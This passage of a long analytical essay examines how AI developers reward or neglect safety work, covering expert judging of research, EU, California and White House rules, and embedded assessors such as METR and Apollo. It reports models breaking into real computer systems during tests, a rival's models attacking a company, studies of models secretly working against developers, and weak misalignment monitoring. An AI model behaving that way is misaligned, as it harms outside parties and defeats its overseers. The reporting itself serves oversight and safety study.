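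The period was also quiet only for Anthropic. A rival's models had attacked another company four months earlier, and Anthropic could learn from that as nuclear operators learn from one another's accidents. The decision is still useful evidence of the company's priorities, because a delay at the frontier costs much more than a statement about safety. The decision might also benefit Anthropic commercially. Barkett and colleagues observe that public concern about safety is part of some developers' commercial identity.

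Outsiders can learn little about careers at Anthropic from the delay, however, because a chief executive can order one without risking a poor appraisal from a manager. The company has not said whether junior staff had asked for a delay, or what happened to them if they had.

### How anyone judges safety research

Much of the preventive work at AI developers is research, and employers usually judge researchers by things they can count, which don't include the harm a researcher prevented. Employers can count papers and citations, and they can see whether a new training method raises a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks.

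Suppose one researcher develops a method that raises the share of harmful requests a model refuses from 90% to 96%. She can publish the result, and any hiring manager will understand it. A second researcher discovers that her company's monitoring misses a kind of activity, and persuades another team to spend a month fixing it. She may be unable to publish anything for security reasons, and if the fix works, there will be no incident. The second researcher's work could easily be more valuable, but only a few colleagues would know about it.

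Korbak and Balesni did both published research and incident investigation. According to a comment that thezvi quotes, they led an influential paper on monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. The paper will help them with their next employer. Most of their work on the Hugging Face investigation is confidential, and it became part of a dispute over why they lost their jobs.

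When careers depend on benchmark scores, people may also work just to raise the scores, as the missile officers at Malmstrom did. Barkett and colleagues warn that developers treat good results on standard tests as evidence of safety, although models that did well on these tests have behaved in worrying ways that the tests were not designed to detect.

The alternative is to ask experts which research is most worthwhile, but experts often disagree. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton used 92 pairs of safety research proposals in which experts had labelled the better proposal. They estimated that a human judge would match the labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

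If a developer let one such judge choose between two proposals, then nearly a quarter of the time the judge would pick the one the experts had rated lower. Using more judges helps. If five people judged independently, each with a 77% chance of matching the label, the majority would match it about 92% of the time. A company could easily apply this by asking several researchers from different teams to assess a colleague's plans, instead of relying on one manager.

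But the judges would have to be independent, and researchers in the same company read the same papers and are often enthusiastic about the same ideas. If all five overrate a fashionable method, a majority vote won't correct the error. The labels are also only experts' opinions, so matching every one would not show that the research the panel chose would prevent any harm.

Developers can't yet hand the task to AI either. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched 60% of the labels. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would do that well about once in 25 attempts. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

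These difficulties partly excuse managers who rely on papers and benchmarks, but they are also a reason to treat those measures as weak evidence and to look at researchers' decisions as well. A promotion panel could ask what a researcher did when a test gave an unwelcome result, whether she told the people who could act on it, and whether she kept raising it until they acted.

### How far the older industries are a guide

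Barkett and colleagues think AI developers may be drifting towards failure in the way that NASA did before *Challenger*. From that disaster, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, they draw four warning signs:

- Commercial or political pressure makes people treat safety work as an obstacle.
- People take the absence of a disaster as proof that the work is safe.
- Information about danger doesn't reach those who could act on it.
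- Outside overseers grow too close to the organisations they oversee.

They argue that all four are present in AI development. Developers compete to release models first, and they write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety tests. Under these conditions, a company could drift even if its staff completed every required procedure.

The weak point of Barkett and colleagues' argument is the choice of cases. They picked three famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often the same conditions end in failure. They also concede that there is no "smoking gun" for drift in AI. Safety researchers' resignations, for instance, are consistent with drift, but also with companies learning and adapting under difficult conditions.

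Kroll and colleagues draw on many of the same accidents and pay more attention to incentives. They say that AI developers' internal targets reward releases and growth, and that safety reviewers cannot veto a launch. This is plausible, but no one can confirm it unless the companies make their targets public.

Silicon Valley Bank shows the risk of letting the people responsible for a test change it. A stress test by the bank's risk staff showed that rising interest rates would sharply reduce the value of its bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. An AI developer that sets its own danger thresholds could likewise change one when a profitable AI model exceeds it.

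Kroll and colleagues also recommend giving "curmudgeons" a formal part in development. These are people whose job is to question safety claims and look for ways a system could fail. They cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group knew the person was only playing a role. To be effective, a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Staff would learn whether the protection was real only when the critic objected to something important.

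David Manheim, who studies policy on AI risks, gives several reasons why a safety culture may be harder to build in AI than in older industries. The first is that it usually depends on agreement about the risks. Reactor operators all want to avoid a meltdown, but in AI even the critics disagree about which dangers matter. Barkett and colleagues worry about a failure so large that society could not recover from it, while Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on hypothetical future systems and want attention on harms from systems in use. A company has trouble rewarding people for preventing a danger that many of its staff do not believe in.

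Manheim also notes that people take more care when a failure would hurt them personally, as it would a pilot or a refinery worker, but most of the harm from an AI failure would probably fall on people other than its developers. Safety cultures in other industries grew around routines such as checklists and exercises, which suit familiar dangers better than new ones. He also doubts that AI developers hire people who care about safety culture. Managers can change the rules in a month, but replacing a workforce takes much longer when it is drawn from academia, where few researchers expect their work to be dangerous, and from start-ups that prize speed.

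He made these points before the incidents of 2026, which have weakened one of them. Staff at OpenAI now have to respond to alarms about their own models within half an hour, the kind of frequent practice he found missing. This practice covers only behaviour the monitoring system can recognise, so it may do little for dangers nobody has thought to monitor.

Barkett and colleagues propose that outsiders can tell whether a developer is learning or drifting by checking what happened just before it revised its safety rules. A company that is learning should change its rules after new evidence about danger, while one that is drifting should relax them in response to competitors. OpenAI's record so far is mixed. In April 2025 it wrote into its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous models, that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable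 safeguards. The rewrite it announced in August 2026 followed an incident and worrying test results.

Developers could run a similar check on careers, using records that only they hold. A company could list everyone who formally objected to a release over the past three years and compare their promotion rate with that of similar colleagues. Small numbers would limit what it could learn. If 20 people had objected and 30% of similar colleagues had been promoted, the company would expect six promotions among the 20, but anything from two to ten could easily be due to chance, while none would be hard to attribute to chance.

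## What codes, laws and outside assessors ask of AI developers' incentives

AI developers seldom disclose their promotion and bonus records voluntarily, so it matters whether anyone can require them to reward safety work, or at least show how they treat the people who do it. Since 2025 the European Union, California and the White House have each set out rules or commitments on how developers manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside assessors into their offices.

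### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models sold in Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that gives developers one way to comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to manage these risks under the Act.

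Commitment 8 concerns how a company organises and supports its safety work. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for risk into four roles:

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or product, and the managers under them |
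| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product |
| Assurance | An internal auditor or equivalent, who tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate |

A company that fills all four roles this way normally counts as having met the measure, though it may choose another arrangement. The head of research is responsible for the risks from new models, so he can't treat them as the safety department's problem. But he also has to deliver models, so an executive without that duty must monitor how he manages the risks. OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026, so to fit this arrangement it would need someone outside research to do the monitoring.

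Measure 8.1 doesn't give the monitoring executive the power to stop a release, a power the *Columbia* investigators thought an independent safety office needed. It also doesn't specify who decides that executive's bonus.

Measure 8.2 requires a company's leaders to ensure that the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The measure sets no minimum, so a company can call almost any amount "appropriate". A specific share is easier to check. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, so former members could at least compare what they got with the promise.

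Measure 8.3 comes closest to addressing pay and promotion. It requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists seven signs of one. These include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that staff use and managers act on. Another is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who informs the authorities about a systemic risk on reasonable grounds. The code counts dismissal, demotion and negative evaluations as retaliation.

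These signs are examples, not requirements, so a company could pay its head of research entirely for meeting release dates and still point to its surveys as proof of a healthy culture. Surveys can also mislead. If a company has 1,000 employees, and the 50 who assess risks are all afraid to raise concerns while everyone else is comfortable doing so, the survey will show that 95% of staff are comfortable.

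### Who signed and what they publish

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. It still has to obey the AI Act, but it can choose how to show that it does.

No signatory appears to have published an explanation of how its bonuses, appraisals or promotions meet Measure 8.3, and the code doesn't require one. Each signatory must write a framework that describes, among other things, how it allocates responsibility for risk, and must notify the EU's AI Office of it. It has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company that wanted to say more could follow METR's model framework, which has separate headings for resources and risk culture.

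The AI Office can see more than the public, because signatories have to keep track of their key risk-management decisions so that they can show the office, on request, that they follow the code. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An official could reasonably ask a signatory which of its executives' bonuses depend on release dates, though there is no public sign yet that anyone has.

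### California's law and the White House accord

SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may have to rely on other laws for protection.

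Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell directors about the reports at least quarterly. An employee can therefore find out whether her warning led to anything, but anonymity keeps her from getting credit for it, as with NASA's aviation reports.

SB 53 affects promotion only by forbidding retaliation. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. This could help an employee fired the week after she complained, but it would do less for one who missed a promotion. If a company promotes 30% of eligible staff each year, about 70% of those who reported a danger would be passed over even if nobody held the report against them.

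SB 53's whistleblower provision also protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to outside assessors. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, and the provision would not by itself have protected those conversations. The EU code's indicator on retaliation likewise covers only reports to the authorities.

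The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

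The details of the accord reported so far don't cover pay or promotion. A company could meet the December deadline by giving existing staff a new title. The team might then have little authority, like the safety office NASA created after *Challenger*. The January standards will be more informative if they specify who the safety team reports to and what it can stop.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

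In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

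OpenAI announced its own assessments on 16 November, and said they also supported its commitments under the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. It chose METR and three research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ:

| Assessor | Main task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow redactions |
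| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training | Confidential information redacted |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; limits on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
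| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, which has six weeks, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment and will give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could therefore learn about a weakness even if OpenAI's managers kept it out of the public report.

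Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors' team members and chooses which employees they may speak to. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

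Restrictions on conversations between assessors and staff can make preventive work much harder to recognise, because colleagues often know who raised a problem and who ignored it. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance, so an employee with a complaint about her manager will probably stay away. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

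thezvi also notes that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. INPO's evaluators do this at every American nuclear plant and can compare each plant with dozens of others. Nobody can yet compare AI developers this way.

### What METR learned without an accident

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe and explains why. In August 2026 it rated the risk from misaligned models "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

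Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

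A developer whose models are too weak to cause a catastrophe will have a clean record even if its monitoring is poor. Outside reviewers could warn of poor monitoring before the models become more dangerous.

The review has limits as evidence. It was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR received its wider access. They could judge the company's arguments, but they could not tell which employees had done good work or given warnings that managers ignored. Anthropic could also veto publication. The company made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but outsiders would never hear of a review that a company had vetoed.

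Other reviews have also had effects without an accident. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Sometimes preparing for a review helps. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. While assembling records for METR in August, staff noticed that the search had missed some, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

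Risk reports can also reveal lapses that had no known consequences. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on 133 million chats with contractors over 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A promotion panel could recognise whoever found the gap for preventive work, but it could also ask why nobody had found it sooner.

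When outside assessors get wider access, they see more confidential material, so more of their reports is redacted. In November METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research again, this time with extensive private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers know that evidence is missing but can't check whether it supports those conclusions.

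### Prevention or paperwork

All these arrangements create work that a company can count, such as frameworks, surveys, audits and replies to assessors. Safety staff could spend more time on this work and less on finding faults, as the safety professionals in Provan, Rae and Dekker's study did.

Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its own safety policy and has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point, because a company that could be fined for breaking any voluntary promise would probably promise less. But regulators who checked only the compliance framework could find no violations even if the company weakened the safety policy, which does more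 to prevent harm.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He argued in an essay that specific rules and new laws were not enough without a change of culture (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). He knew better than most how much effort went into those reports, but he had just quit in protest and was not a neutral witness. Rules can still affect culture if they protect people who object. An engineer is more likely to report a dangerous result if the law makes it expensive to fire her.

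Finding out whether a rule improves prevention requires measuring more than compliance. An assessor could hide 100 examples of forbidden behaviour in the records that a developer's monitoring system checks. If the system caught 60 before the rule and 62 in a similar test a year later, the difference could easily be chance. A rise to 80 would be hard to explain by chance and would show that prevention had improved, though the company might have improved its monitoring for other reasons, such as an attack on a rival. Assessors could also report faults and record how long managers take to fix them, and whether managers delay a release to do so.

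Such tests would not show whether the people who made the improvement were rewarded for it. Finding out would require access to appraisals, bonuses and promotion decisions. METR has the same access at Anthropic as a risk assessment team, which probably doesn't extend to colleagues' personnel files. None of the announced assessments at OpenAI covers careers. The AI Office could ask for this information under Measure 8.3. A court might also obtain some of it through California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, which alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's bonus rules and promotion records would be relevant evidence for either side.
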